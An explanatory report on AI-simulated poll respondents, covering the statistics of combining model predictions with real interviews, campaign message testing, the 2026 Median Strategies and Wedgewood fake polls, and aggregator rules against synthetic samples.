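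A pollster should count a simulation as that many people, however many agents it contains. If the institute's simulation was worth 20 people, the 114 agents together should have counted as 20. The result in the example would then be 48.6%, and the poll would be about as precise as one with 393 interviews. Counting them as 114 does more harm than leaving them out. If n is the number of people, w the weight given to the simulation and r what it is worth, the average squared error, compared with that of the interviews alone, is:

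n(n + w² / r) / (n + w)² = 373 × (373 + 114² / 20) / 487² = 1.61

The error is 61% larger, so the enlarged poll is only as accurate as 232 interviews. By the same formula, the 114 agents would have helped only if the simulation was as accurate as a poll of at least 49 people, roughly what the best of the sixteen models achieved. This assumes the 373 people were a random sample. If they were not, their answers were less informative, and the agents would compare somewhat better.

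The available accounts of the essay do not mention hybrid samples, so whether its argument applies to them must be inferred. Echo Group reads the essay as covering results that involved no people, in which case the argument would not apply to this poll, which included 373. But 23% of the sample does not summarize anyone's beliefs, so Weatherby and Recht's first premise seems to rule out the 50.8% result and accept the 48%.

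### Correcting the model with interviews

A sounder method keeps the agents out of the sample and uses the interviews to measure how wrong the model is. Statisticians call it model-assisted estimation or, in a recent form, prediction-powered inference. For an average, it uses the same formula as the survey calibration that Recht describes, adding the average gap between real and predicted answers to the model's figure for the population. Suppose that the model's predictions average 60% in favor across a large file of people's traits, such as census records. In a random sample of 373 real people, 48% are in favor, but the model, given only their traits, predicts 59%. The result is:

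estimate = 60 + (48 − 59) = 49

The model's average was 11 points too high for the people interviewed. The estimate is still a point above the raw 48% because the model's average is a point higher for the population than for the sample. This suggests the sample has slightly too few of the kinds of people who tend to say yes.

A constant error in the model does not change the estimate. If all its predictions were 20 points higher, the estimate would be 80 + (48 − 79), which is still 49. Pooling does not correct such an error, because the pollster never compares the model's predictions about people with those people's own answers.

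The method can also make a poll more precise. The interviews now have to establish only the average gap between answers and predictions, which is easier if the gaps vary less from person to person than the answers do. If the model is poor, the gaps may vary more, and using it makes the estimate worse. Pollsters can prevent this with a coefficient, λ, that sets how far they rely on the model:

estimate = 48 + λ × (60 − 59)

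A λ of 1 gives the 49% above, and a λ of 0 gives the ordinary poll. Let a be the standard deviation of people's answers, b that of the predictions, and ρ the correlation between the two. If the file is very large, then:

variance of the estimate = (a² − 2λρab + λ²b²) / n

The variance is smallest when λ = ρa / b, where it equals a²(1 − ρ²) / n. The ordinary poll has a variance of a² / n, so choosing this λ multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ².

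With a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by a quarter, so 373 interviews are as precise as about 497 (373 / 0.75), and the margin of error is 4.4 points. Pooling appeared to give the same margin only because it counted agents as people. The gain is much smaller when the correlation is weak. The digital twins in the Columbia study had an average correlation of 0.20 with their human originals, which would make 373 interviews as precise as about 389 (373 / 0.96).

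Above all, the people interviewed must be a random sample, or the pollster's weights must make up for whoever is missing. Suppose that true support is 54%, but opponents were more willing to answer than supporters with the same traits. If the model overestimates support by 6 points in the whole population but by 11 points among those interviewed, the method subtracts 11 and still returns 49%. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, present the method as a way to make an estimate more precise and warn that it does not make a sample representative. If the institute's online respondents had signed themselves up, the survey would not have met this condition, however good the model was.

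The file and the sample must also describe the same population and record traits the same way. If the model has learned from the answers it is supposed to predict, the gaps will look too small.

A pollster who already weights the sample may gain little more from the model. If weighting by education and past vote raises the model's average for the sample from 59 to 60, the estimate is the same as the weighted result without the model.

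### How much a combination gains

Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who studies human and machine behavior at Princeton, told Key that a well-established framework exists for strengthening surveys by combining real and synthetic respondents, and called it "kind of like magic". Wei and Zhu measured modest gains when they tried the method on 83 outcomes from two large American surveys, the General Social Survey and the National Health Interview Survey, with the Census Bureau's American Community Survey as the large file. Statistical models trained on survey data improved the precision of estimated averages as much as 7 to 12% more interviews would have. LLMs also helped, but less.

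For the institute's 373 people, a gain of 7 to 12% would be equivalent to 26 to 45 more interviews. That is useful if the predictions cost little, but far below the 114 that the institute added. Wei and Zhu found larger gains for health than for opinions, and larger gains for averages than for relationships between traits and outcomes.

A correlation of 0.5, which means that the predictions account for 25% of the differences between people, is therefore an optimistic example for many questions. Wei and Zhu recall a competition in which 160 teams used thousands of facts about children's earlier lives to predict how they were doing at 15. The best predictions accounted for about 23% of the differences in material hardship, 19% of the differences in school grades, and less for the other outcomes. Political questions that closely follow party are easier to predict, but pollsters already use much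 of that information in their weights.

LLMs have one advantage over conventional statistical models, in that they need only the question and the respondent's profile, not earlier answers to the same or a similar question. They could therefore help with a new question, as long as the pollster still surveys real people.

Weatherby and Recht's argument does not seem to apply to this method, because everyone in the sample is a person and the model does much the same job as weighting in an ordinary poll. This is an inference about the essay, but Recht accepts that a good prediction can lower a survey's variance. Someone who dislikes how much ordinary polls depend on models could still object to adding another.

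Another way to combine a model with a survey is to put real survey results into the model's prompt. Bang and colleagues did this with 246 questions from a weekly American poll by *The Economist* and YouGov. With no results in its prompt, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was worth about 31 people. It was worth 38.5 when given the real results of three other questions from the same survey, and 50.5 when given the results of half the survey. Recent results from other pollsters hardly helped.

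This doesn't make it safe to drop a question and let the model fill in the answer. A poll of 50 people has a margin of error of 14 points. The average also hides large failures. In the tests on older surveys, the worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. If the pollster published the model's answer as a finding, the essay's argument against silicon samples would apply to it, because nobody answered that question.

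The results for subgroups are more promising. The strongest model's predictions alone were as accurate as polling 27 members of a subgroup, compared with 15 for assuming that the subgroup agreed with the population. When Bang and colleagues gave the model the overall result for the same question, the figure rose to 163. A poll with 100 young adults could in theory use such a prediction to cut its margin of error for them from about 10 points to 6. Ratto, by contrast, had found that models working alone did worse than the survey's average. The kinds of groups may explain part of the difference, because Bang and colleagues included groups defined by party, ideology and past vote, for which the national average is often a very poor guess.

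For a question that pollsters ask repeatedly, an earlier poll is better still. Pollsters repeated 44 of the questions within five weeks, and the earlier result was as informative as surveying 286 people. Adding predictions from models that weren't given the earlier result increased that figure by at most 1%.

These findings also bear on Electric Twin, which averages predictions from different models and prompts. Bang and colleagues found that adding a second model to a stronger one typically raised its worth by only 2.7%, because the models mostly make the same mistakes. On the older surveys, all sixteen together were worth 25 people, compared with 23 for the best one. Warner has pointed out to academic critics that their failures don't show that a system built with far more money and work will fail, and has shared a comparison in which Electric Twin beat the method of a recent academic paper.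 If Electric Twin's system is better, the reason is more likely to be the data that clients supply about their own audiences than the averaging.

### Questionnaires, hypotheses and turnout

Warner sees polls and simulations as different tools. Warner doubts that other data would predict a person's vote more accurately than asking that person, but thinks Electric Twin's system would be useful for estimating turnout. Some other uses also involve no claim about what the public thinks.

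Testing a questionnaire is the clearest case. Suppose a draft asks, "Do you support lower bus fares and more frequent service?" A pollster can use a model to spot that someone may want one and not the other, and to suggest splitting the question in two. The pollster can judge the advice by reading it, without knowing whether the model's answers resemble the public's. Wei and Zhu likewise note that methodologists distinguish pilot studies and design checks from conclusions about a population, which need much stronger validation.

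A model is less reliable at finding questions that people do not understand. The Columbia twins' answers reflected too much knowledge, and a model that can define "reconciliation bill" may easily answer a question about one while half of the real respondents guess. Testing the draft on a dozen people would work better. The essay's argument presumably does not apply to testing drafts on a model, since people answer the final version.

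Simulations can also suggest hypotheses. During Britain's 2024 general election campaign, the polling firm Ipsos had AI personas read statements by local candidates. According to Ipsos' *Marginal Moments*, four out of five personas then preferred a candidate from a party they had not favored before. Summaries of the televised debates had little effect on the personas.

A shift of that size would be hard to believe among real British voters, because few people change party after reading a leaflet, but it is a useful hypothesis. A researcher could test this by sending local statements to a random half of a group of real voters and seeing whether more of them changed their minds than in the other half. Ipsos says that its personas cannot fully replicate human decisions and are likely to help most with early creative work, and it describes its findings as being about the personas.

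Presumably, the essay's argument does not apply to a hypothesis that a researcher later tests with people. It would apply if the researcher stopped at the simulation and reported that local statements win over voters. Recht might object even when the hypothesis is tested with people, since he opposes any social science experiment on LLMs.

Turnout estimates involve behavior rather than opinion. A campaign might use a simulation to predict which supporters are likely to stay at home, then send volunteers to their doors. After the election, official records show who voted, so the campaign can measure the simulation's errors and decide whether to use it again. Weatherby and Recht do not appear to have discussed this use, but their argument about opinion data would not rule it out.

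### Private message testing

Campaigns are also interested in using simulation to choose what to say. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for parties that want to simulate focus groups, which are moderated discussions among perhaps six to ten voters. A party should first ask what the group is for. If it wants to learn how voters form and justify their views, it needs real people, because models tend to be too agreeable, drift from their personas and lose minority opinions. If it wants to compare messages, a simulation may help, but the more serious a mistake would be, the stricter the requirements.

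| What the party wants to do | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| Shortlist messages for internal discussion | Simple prompted personas are acceptable. |
| Make limited, reversible choices, such as scheduling | Simulations should use data about real voters, with a check by people to correct assumptions. |
| Buy advertising or target voters | A check by people is compulsory, and live groups or experiments must support the final decision. |
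| Learn how voters reason about an issue | People must hold the discussion, whatever the risk. AI may only assist. |

Novelli tells Karpas (2026) in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* that a party should not rely on a simulated group to decide whether to enter an alliance.

In an invented example, a party has three messages for swing voters. Simulated voters like message A best but question its credibility, and they show little interest in C. The party then runs three focus groups with real swing voters, who prefer B and doubt A for different reasons than the simulated voters did. It uses the simulation again to see how an opponent might attack B and finds that the cost is a weak point. It then tests a revised version on another live focus group before buying advertisements.

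The example shows why the party should not stop after the first simulation, which would have led it to choose A. Even under the rules, though, the party might have dropped B before any voter heard it if the simulation had ranked B last. A party could guard against this by including one rejected message, chosen at random, in each live group.

Choosing an audience for a message is harder than ranking messages, because it depends on differences between voters. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an article in the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*, cites Bisbee and colleagues' comparison of ChatGPT with real survey respondents. Of the relationships they estimated from simulated answers, 48% differed significantly from those estimated from real answers, and nearly a third of these, or about 15% of the total, pointed in the opposite direction. A campaign relying on such a model might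 send a message about taxes to older voters when it appeals more to younger ones.

Novelli and colleagues also warn that a faction within a party could commission simulations until one supports its position, so they want one team to order the work and another to interpret it. They fear that strategists who can get simulated answers within hours will lose the skill of listening to voters. They would forbid some uses no matter how accurate the simulation is, including optimizing disinformation and designing messages that discourage particular groups from voting.

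One of their rules resembles the essay's objection to false polls. Under it, parties should keep simulated results separate from live evidence in their own reports and never present them to outsiders as authentic public opinion. A party that follows this rule does not mislead readers, so the essay's argument about passing off fiction as knowledge does not seem to apply to private message testing, though this too is an inference.

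Private results can still reach the public indirectly. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas of a concern that political leaders will learn from AI what the public supposedly thinks and then reflect it back to the public. A candidate who uses a simulation to choose between two slogans makes no claim about anyone's opinion. But if the candidate then tells a reporter that voters in the district want rent control, based only on the simulation, the essay's argument fully applies, even though the campaign never published a poll.

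## False polls in public debate and the rules meant to stop them

Weatherby and Recht warn that simulated polls can influence public opinion as well as misreport it. Some evidence on this comes from polls that were made up without even a silicon sample. In August 2026, a previously unknown firm called Median Strategies published results for three races. About two weeks after the firm first appeared, it admitted that it had invented all of them.

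### The Median Strategies polls

Median's polls put Francesca Hong 23 points ahead of David Crowley in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, Governor Joe Lombardo five points ahead in Nevada, and Mayor Karen Bass nearly 12 points ahead of city council member Nithya Raman in Los Angeles. The Los Angeles poll was three pages long, and its methodology section was one sentence, according to NOTUS's *Fake Poll Showing LA Mayor Karen Bass Leading Was a ‘Social Experiment’*.

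The poll still looked plausible. Mancini (2026), in *Poll showing LA Mayor Karen Bass leading Nithya Raman*, reports a claimed sample of 560 respondents and a claimed margin of error of 4.1 points. The usual formula gives that margin for 560 people, but anyone can calculate it without conducting interviews.

The other figures offered a better clue. Median claimed that 16% of its respondents had voted in the primary for Spencer Pratt, a Republican, and that 85% of those now backed Bass, a Democrat, while 7% backed Raman. Their contribution to Bass's lead was:

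0.16 × (85 − 7) = 12.5 points

That is slightly more than the whole lead, so the other 84% of the sample must have been almost evenly split. The result depended on about 90 Pratt voters backing the mayor. They might have done so, since Raman is more progressive than the mayor, but a reporter who had worked this out could have asked the pollster about it.

Bass cited the poll on social media as a sign of "gaining momentum". The California Post and several local television and radio stations also reported it, evidently without verifying it. After the hoax came out, Bass's spokesman told CalMatters (2026) that the campaign's leaders had read the polling memo and thought it legitimate because multiple news outlets had reported on the poll.

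*The New York Times*, Real Clear Politics and FiftyPlusOne, the main aggregators that collect and average polls, all kept Median out of their databases, according to the Associated Press report *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026). Will Davis of the *Times* said that the Los Angeles poll lacked basic information about how Median had conducted it and who was behind it. Mary Radcliffe, head of research at FiftyPlusOne, asked where Median had got the voter file for its Wisconsin poll and which company had reached part of the sample, but Median did not answer.

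Median withdrew its polls on 17 August, after a *Los Angeles Times* reporter asked to speak with its pollster, and called them a "short-term social experiment". Its operator was anonymous until later that week, when Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old recent graduate, told *The Guardian* that he had run Median alone to test how easily fake polls could spread. Mediaite's *21-Year-Old Reveals Himself as Author of Widely Reported Fake Election Polls* reports that Prakash built the website with AI but does not suggest that AI produced the numbers.

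The affair is therefore not an example of silicon sampling, because Median, unlike Aaru, had no simulation that could be compared with the public's answers. But readers of Bass's post, like readers of Axios' story about doctors and nurses, saw a claim about the public and had no reason to doubt that people had answered a survey.

### Wedgewood Polls

Wedgewood Polls, a more careful forger, got past the checks that had stopped Median. It released surveys of midterm races from June to October 2026, and the *Times* cited about 15 of them. *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* (Greene, 2026) reports that Newsweek, MS NOW and POLITICO also used its numbers. *How Wedgewood’s sham polls fooled the media* (Roth Smith, 2026) reports that Decision Desk HQ and Silver Bulletin included them in their polling averages.

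Wedgewood answered when the *Times* asked who its pollsters were, how it drew its samples and who paid for them. It gave FiftyPlusOne the names of a Republican and a Democrat, and FiftyPlusOne confirmed that one of them had worked in polling before. In August, Radcliffe had said that Median could have got through by giving plausible answers to her questions, which Wedgewood was already doing.

Real Clear Politics turned Wedgewood down for simpler reasons. Its director of polling aggregation told Clement (2026, *Another fraudulent pollster is out of business*) that the firm had no track record, staff directory or social media history, and that its website looked like a placeholder.

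FiftyPlusOne became suspicious in October, when Wedgewood published a poll showing a close Senate race in Mississippi only hours after a well-known forecaster had moved the race out of its safest category. It asked for the raw data, which Wedgewood provided. The sample matched the state's population surprisingly well for an opt-in survey without quotas. So FiftyPlusOne spent $900 on a survey of its own, with the same questions and the same online provider, Pollfish:

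- In FiftyPlusOne's raw sample, 48% of respondents were white and 48% were Black. In Wedgewood's, 67% were white.
- Pollfish's identification numbers for respondents had nine or ten digits, and some included dashes. Wedgewood's all had nine digits and no dashes.
- Another number in the Pollfish file closely followed the time at which each person finished. In Wedgewood's file, the two were unrelated.

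When FiftyPlusOne asked for comment, Wedgewood confessed on social media and, like Median, described its work as an experiment. But Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026) point out in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* that Wedgewood had also collected money from donors to pay for polls. They say that AI tools have made it easier to produce documents that look like a real firm's, though the published accounts do not show that Wedgewood used any.

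The *Times* removed the polls from its stories. Some candidates told Greene that the fake numbers had directly harmed their campaigns. That is plausible, but a candidate who was trailing anyway has a reason to blame a false poll.

### Whether voters follow a reported majority

A false poll can shape opinion most directly by leading people to adopt the view it attributes to the majority. Some studies find such a bandwagon effect, according to The New York Review of Books, but others find an underdog effect, in which people rally to the side that is behind. Both may happen at once. If 2% of voters move to the leader and another 2% move to the trailing candidate, the totals stay the same although one voter in 25 has changed sides.

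Even a tiny effect could matter in a close race. Crowley beat Hong by half a point, so a different choice by about one voter in 400 could have reversed the result. An experiment would struggle to find an effect that small. Suppose researchers showed a poll to one group, showed nothing to another and compared their votes. To get a margin of error of 0.25 points on the difference, they would need:

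n = 0.5 × (1.96 / 0.0025)² ≈ 307,000 people in each group

Ordinary experiments can therefore show whether polls sway many people, but they cannot rule out an effect large enough to decide a race like Wisconsin's.

The Wisconsin primary result reveals little about how Median's poll affected voters. Hong lost even though the poll suggested she would win, but it may have won her some votes, or lost her some by making supporters complacent. Its effect also can't be separated from that of genuine polls. The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, notes that several of these, including one from Marquette University Law School, also had Hong more than 20 points ahead.

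There is firmer evidence that people form opinions on unfamiliar subjects from very small cues. In 1980, researchers asked Americans whether to repeal "the 1975 Public Affairs Act", and a third gave an opinion although no such act existed. *The Washington Post* repeated the experiment in 1995 with similar results. When interviewers said that President Clinton wanted the act repealed, or that the Republicans did, the share giving an opinion rose to over half.

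The cue in that experiment was a politician's position, and a poll result might have less influence. Still, the experiment suggests that false polls are more likely to sway people on obscure questions than on familiar ones. Few voters would change their view of the president because of one survey, but many have no settled view on, say, how long Medicaid should cover a mother after a birth. In Verasight's tests, simulations also tended to be least accurate on less familiar questions, so a simulated poll could be furthest from the truth on the subjects where readers are most likely to believe it.

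### Politicians and journalists who believe the numbers

Most of the direct evidence of harm concerns people who use polls in their work. Bass's campaign promoted a lead that did not exist, and Raman's campaign then attacked Bass's campaign for failing to check the source. For months, reporters used Wedgewood's invented polls to describe races. These acts are documented, so no experiment is needed to show that the people involved were acting on false information.

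Betting prices roughly show how much one false poll changed expectations. On Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, the price of a contract that pays $1 if Bass wins rose from about 63 to 65 cents within fifteen minutes, which means traders raised their estimate of Bass's chances by roughly 2 points. On Polymarket, a similar site, about twenty accounts bought thousands of contracts within six minutes of Bass's post, in a market where a typical trade had been under $10. Peoples and colleagues found no discernible movement after the Wisconsin and Nevada polls. Bass's endorsement may explain the difference, though three polls are too few to establish that.

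Genuine polls can also give a false picture of voters and affect major decisions. Days before the 2016 election, James Comey, then director of the FBI, told the public that the bureau had resumed its investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails. Comey later wrote that he had assumed from media polling that Clinton would win. Those polls used real respondents, so the episode is not evidence against simulation in particular.

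Mark Baldassare, survey director at the Public Policy Institute of California, told CalMatters that donors and political groups use polls to decide which candidates to support. Campaigns therefore have a reason to commission flattering polls. Lis Smith, a Democratic strategist, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that "every candidate in 2028 will have their own cooked poll factory". AI simulation would make such polls cheaper to produce and would let candidates say, truthfully, that the numbers came from a recognized method.

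Jennifer Stromer-Galley worries about the next step, in which politicians reflect AI-made opinion back to the public. She told Karpas that because politicians help set the agenda, the resulting shared reality would have artificiality at its core. For example, if a simulation wrongly showed that suburban parents had turned against a school program, a governor who believed it might announce that parents were losing patience. Reporters might then look for parents who agreed, and other parents might start to wonder what was wrong with the program. Each step is plausible, but the argument comes from reasoning about how politicians influence the public, and none of the 2026 cases included every step.

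Stromer-Galley thinks "we've never had access to true public opinion", because human focus groups left out both the poor and the rich and had too many white, middle-class and educated members. She considers AI even further removed, because it learns from the small part of the public that writes on sites such as Twitter and Reddit.

Critics of polling have argued that polls with human respondents manufacture opinion too. In 1949 the political scientist Lindsay Rogers wrote that George Gallup was listening to democracy's "baby talk" instead of taking its pulse, since a pollster learns only how people would answer certain questions with yes, no or don't know. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu thought public opinion was too shapeless and changeable to express as a single number. The answers about the Public Affairs Act support their argument. A newspaper could have printed that a third of Americans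 had a view on repealing it, even though the survey had created that view.

This criticism weakens the essay's contrast between influencing opinion and merely reporting it, because an ordinary poll can do both. An ordinary poll can create opinions by pressing people for an answer, but unlike a simulated poll, it also gives them a chance to show that they have none. In 1980, two thirds of the respondents gave no opinion on the act, and the researchers could count them. When Verasight simulated answers, its researchers had to give the model a rough figure for how many people would be undecided.

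### When polls and models feed each other

A third danger is that simulations learn from polls and then enter the polling averages that later simulations learn from. FiftyPlusOne warns that actual public opinion could get lost in such a loop. It argues that averages work because pollsters make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Two simulations may rely on the same texts, the same assumptions about demographic groups and the same earlier polls, so their mistakes are more likely to coincide.

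A standard formula shows how much this matters. If each of n results has a typical error of σ, and the errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

variance of the average = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ten results are each typically 4 points off and their errors are independent, their average is typically 1.3 points off. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically 3.0 points off, and adding ninety more results only lowers this to 2.8. Human polls also share some errors, as in 2016, when they underestimated Donald Trump's support, but different pollsters at least question different people.

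FiftyPlusOne cites some evidence that models share errors. For the February 2026 paper *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, researchers repeatedly asked several models about the 2024 campaign and compared the answers with high-quality polls. Every model overestimated how favorably the public saw Kamala Harris, often by a lot.

The effect of a loop can be worked out for a simple case. Let s be the share of simulations in an average. Suppose that the real polls are correct, and that each simulation returns the previous average plus an error of its own, b. Then:

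new average = (1 − s) × truth + s × (old average + b)

After many rounds, the average settles at a constant distance from the truth:

error = s × b / (1 − s)

If each simulation adds 2 points, the results are:

| Share of simulations in the average | Error after many rounds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 points |
| 25% | 0.7 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 80% | 8.0 |
| 100% | Grows by 2 points every round |

A few simulations do little damage, because the real polls keep correcting the average. The danger rises steeply once simulations outnumber real polls, and with no real polls at all, nothing limits the error. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* calls this extreme "epistemic collapse", meaning that opinion research would lose its connection with the people it is supposed to represent. The example exaggerates the problem because a real simulation would draw on more than the latest average, but it also understates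 the problem because real polls have errors too.

Data support only part of the loop, mainly that models follow polls. Verasight's agents moved toward a national estimate when they received one, and Wheeler's chatbots changed their Senate forecasts when they could not see polls. There is much less evidence that simulations feed back into polling averages, partly because aggregators such as FiftyPlusOne refuse to include them. The claim that errors grow over many rounds so far rests on reasoning rather than data.

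The forgeries show how a polling average can include numbers that nobody measured. Forgers want to avoid suspicion, so they have good reason to stay close to existing polls. Median's 23-point lead for Hong was close to them, whether by design or not, and Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) describes it as reinforcing a broader consensus. That consensus was wrong by about 20 points, so anyone who counted Median's poll as independent confirmation would have become more confident in the mistake.

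A false poll moves an average more when there are fewer other polls. Clement found that pollsters who did not name their staff online, including Wedgewood, accounted for 14% of the polls that the *Times* tracked on national support for Congress and on competitive Senate races. Even if all of these had been 5 points off in the same direction, a simple average would have moved by only 0.7 points. In a primary with four polls, one false poll that is 8 points off moves the average by 2 points.

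### What the rules cover

FiftyPlusOne adopted its policy in March 2026, after the Axios story and the Public Sentiment Institute's mixed sample. It will not include in its averages or forecasts any poll with AI-generated respondents, or any prediction made purely with a statistical model. It gave two reasons. The first is that polls are meant to ask people how they feel and so give them a voice. The second is that its models require an estimate of how much information each result contains, which the number of synthetic respondents does not provide. The first reason would still apply if simulations became perfectly accurate, but a good record of past errors could eventually address much of the second.

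Silver Bulletin already excludes MRP results from its averages, and by the same reasoning it would exclude silicon samples. This kind of rule did not exclude Wedgewood, because Wedgewood claimed to have interviewed people.

Pew Research Center's rule for its own work is to interview only real people and use AI respondents only in experiments. Gallup has made a similar promise but may publish clearly labeled simulated findings.

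AAPOR (2026), the association of American survey researchers, responded to Median with a statement that "legitimate polls are based on responses from the public". Read literally, that rules out silicon samples, though AAPOR was condemning a firm that had invented its data, which a company that openly reports a simulation has not done. AAPOR also says legitimate firms disclose their methods, and advises journalists to ask about them. The Insights Association, a trade body for market research, likewise called for "vigilance and transparency", according to Research Live's *Insights Association calls for vigilance after fake US polls*.

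Newsrooms have their own checks. The Associated Press verifies that a poll meets high standards of transparency and method before writing about it, and it did not report any of Median's polls. The *Times* requires basic information about a poll and the people behind it. Both organizations are checking whether a poll is sound, which would normally reveal that it had no respondents.

The Axios story about maternal health is a useful test of all these rules because the pollster was a real company and its client had disclosed the simulation, though only in a note near the end.

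| Rule | Would it have prevented the error at Axios? |
|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne: no synthetic or mixed samples in averages | No, because Axios was not compiling an average. A newsroom with the same rule would have dropped the finding. |
| Silver Bulletin: no modeled estimates in averages | No, for the same reason. |
| Pew: interview only real people | No, because it binds only Pew. |
| AAPOR: pollsters disclose their methods, and journalists ask about them | Probably, if Axios had asked who answered the questions. |
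| Associated Press: check transparency and method before writing | Probably, since the summary gave no sample size, dates or question wording. |
| *The New York Times*: require basic information about a poll | Probably, for the same reason. |

The rules that could have helped all require a reporter to ask something before publication. With Aaru's survey, the reporter needed to ask how many people had taken it, and much of the advice given after the Median affair would not have prompted that question. AAPOR urges particular caution when results are "novel or unexpected", but the finding that most people trust doctors and nurses is neither. Baldassare recommends calling the pollster to make sure that there is a real person at the other end, but a call to Aaru would have reached a real person at a real firm.

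### Labels or exclusion

Excluding simulated polls from a polling average works better than labeling them. Readers see one number, and a label on one of the fifty polls behind it would not show them how much that poll had changed the average. An aggregator also loses little by leaving simulations out if they mostly repeat information from polls it already has.

Exclusion, however, penalizes only the firms that admit to using synthetic respondents. If two pollsters each add 100 AI agents to 400 interviews and only one says so, that pollster's survey is dropped from the average, while the other stays in and appears to have 500 respondents. It is also hard to decide which polls to exclude. FiftyPlusOne refuses predictions from "AI-augmented approaches", which could cover a survey that uses a model only to make an estimate from real interviews more precise. Yet an opt-in poll that it accepts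 may contain bogus respondents and answers from bots.

A rule about AI can also miss falsification by people. In August, FiftyPlusOne permanently banned the Public Sentiment Institute for changing answers in a Florida primary poll, not for its AI agents. The institute had admitted moving some respondents from Jay Collins to James Fishback because it thought Collins's support looked too high. FiftyPlusOne treats this as falsifying data in its account of the ban. Fishback's campaign had paid the institute $1,575 for polling in June. The institute had replaced what people said with what it expected them to say, as its AI agents did on a larger scale.

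A ban on simulations in news stories would go too far. Semafor could legitimately report Aaru's forecast of the 2024 election, because its readers knew that AI had produced it and could compare it with the result. Labeling is enough if writers tell readers, in the same sentence as the finding, that the respondents were simulated. Neither Heartland Forward nor Axios did this.

A newsroom could solve this by requiring that any claim about what a share of the public thinks be based on answers from a stated number of people. For Aaru's simulation that number is zero, so the reporter would have to write about simulated respondents instead. The rule would not stop anyone from lying about the number, as Median did when it claimed 560 respondents.

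Only verification helps against liars. FiftyPlusOne now plans to inspect more raw data and to meet new pollsters in person or by video. Video is the weaker check. Axios mentions the case of Arup, an engineering firm that fraudsters cheated out of over $25 million by using deepfakes to impersonate its executives on a video call with a member of staff. Repeating a suspicious survey is harder to defeat, because a forger cannot know in advance what the real respondents will say. Doing this in Mississippi cost $900.
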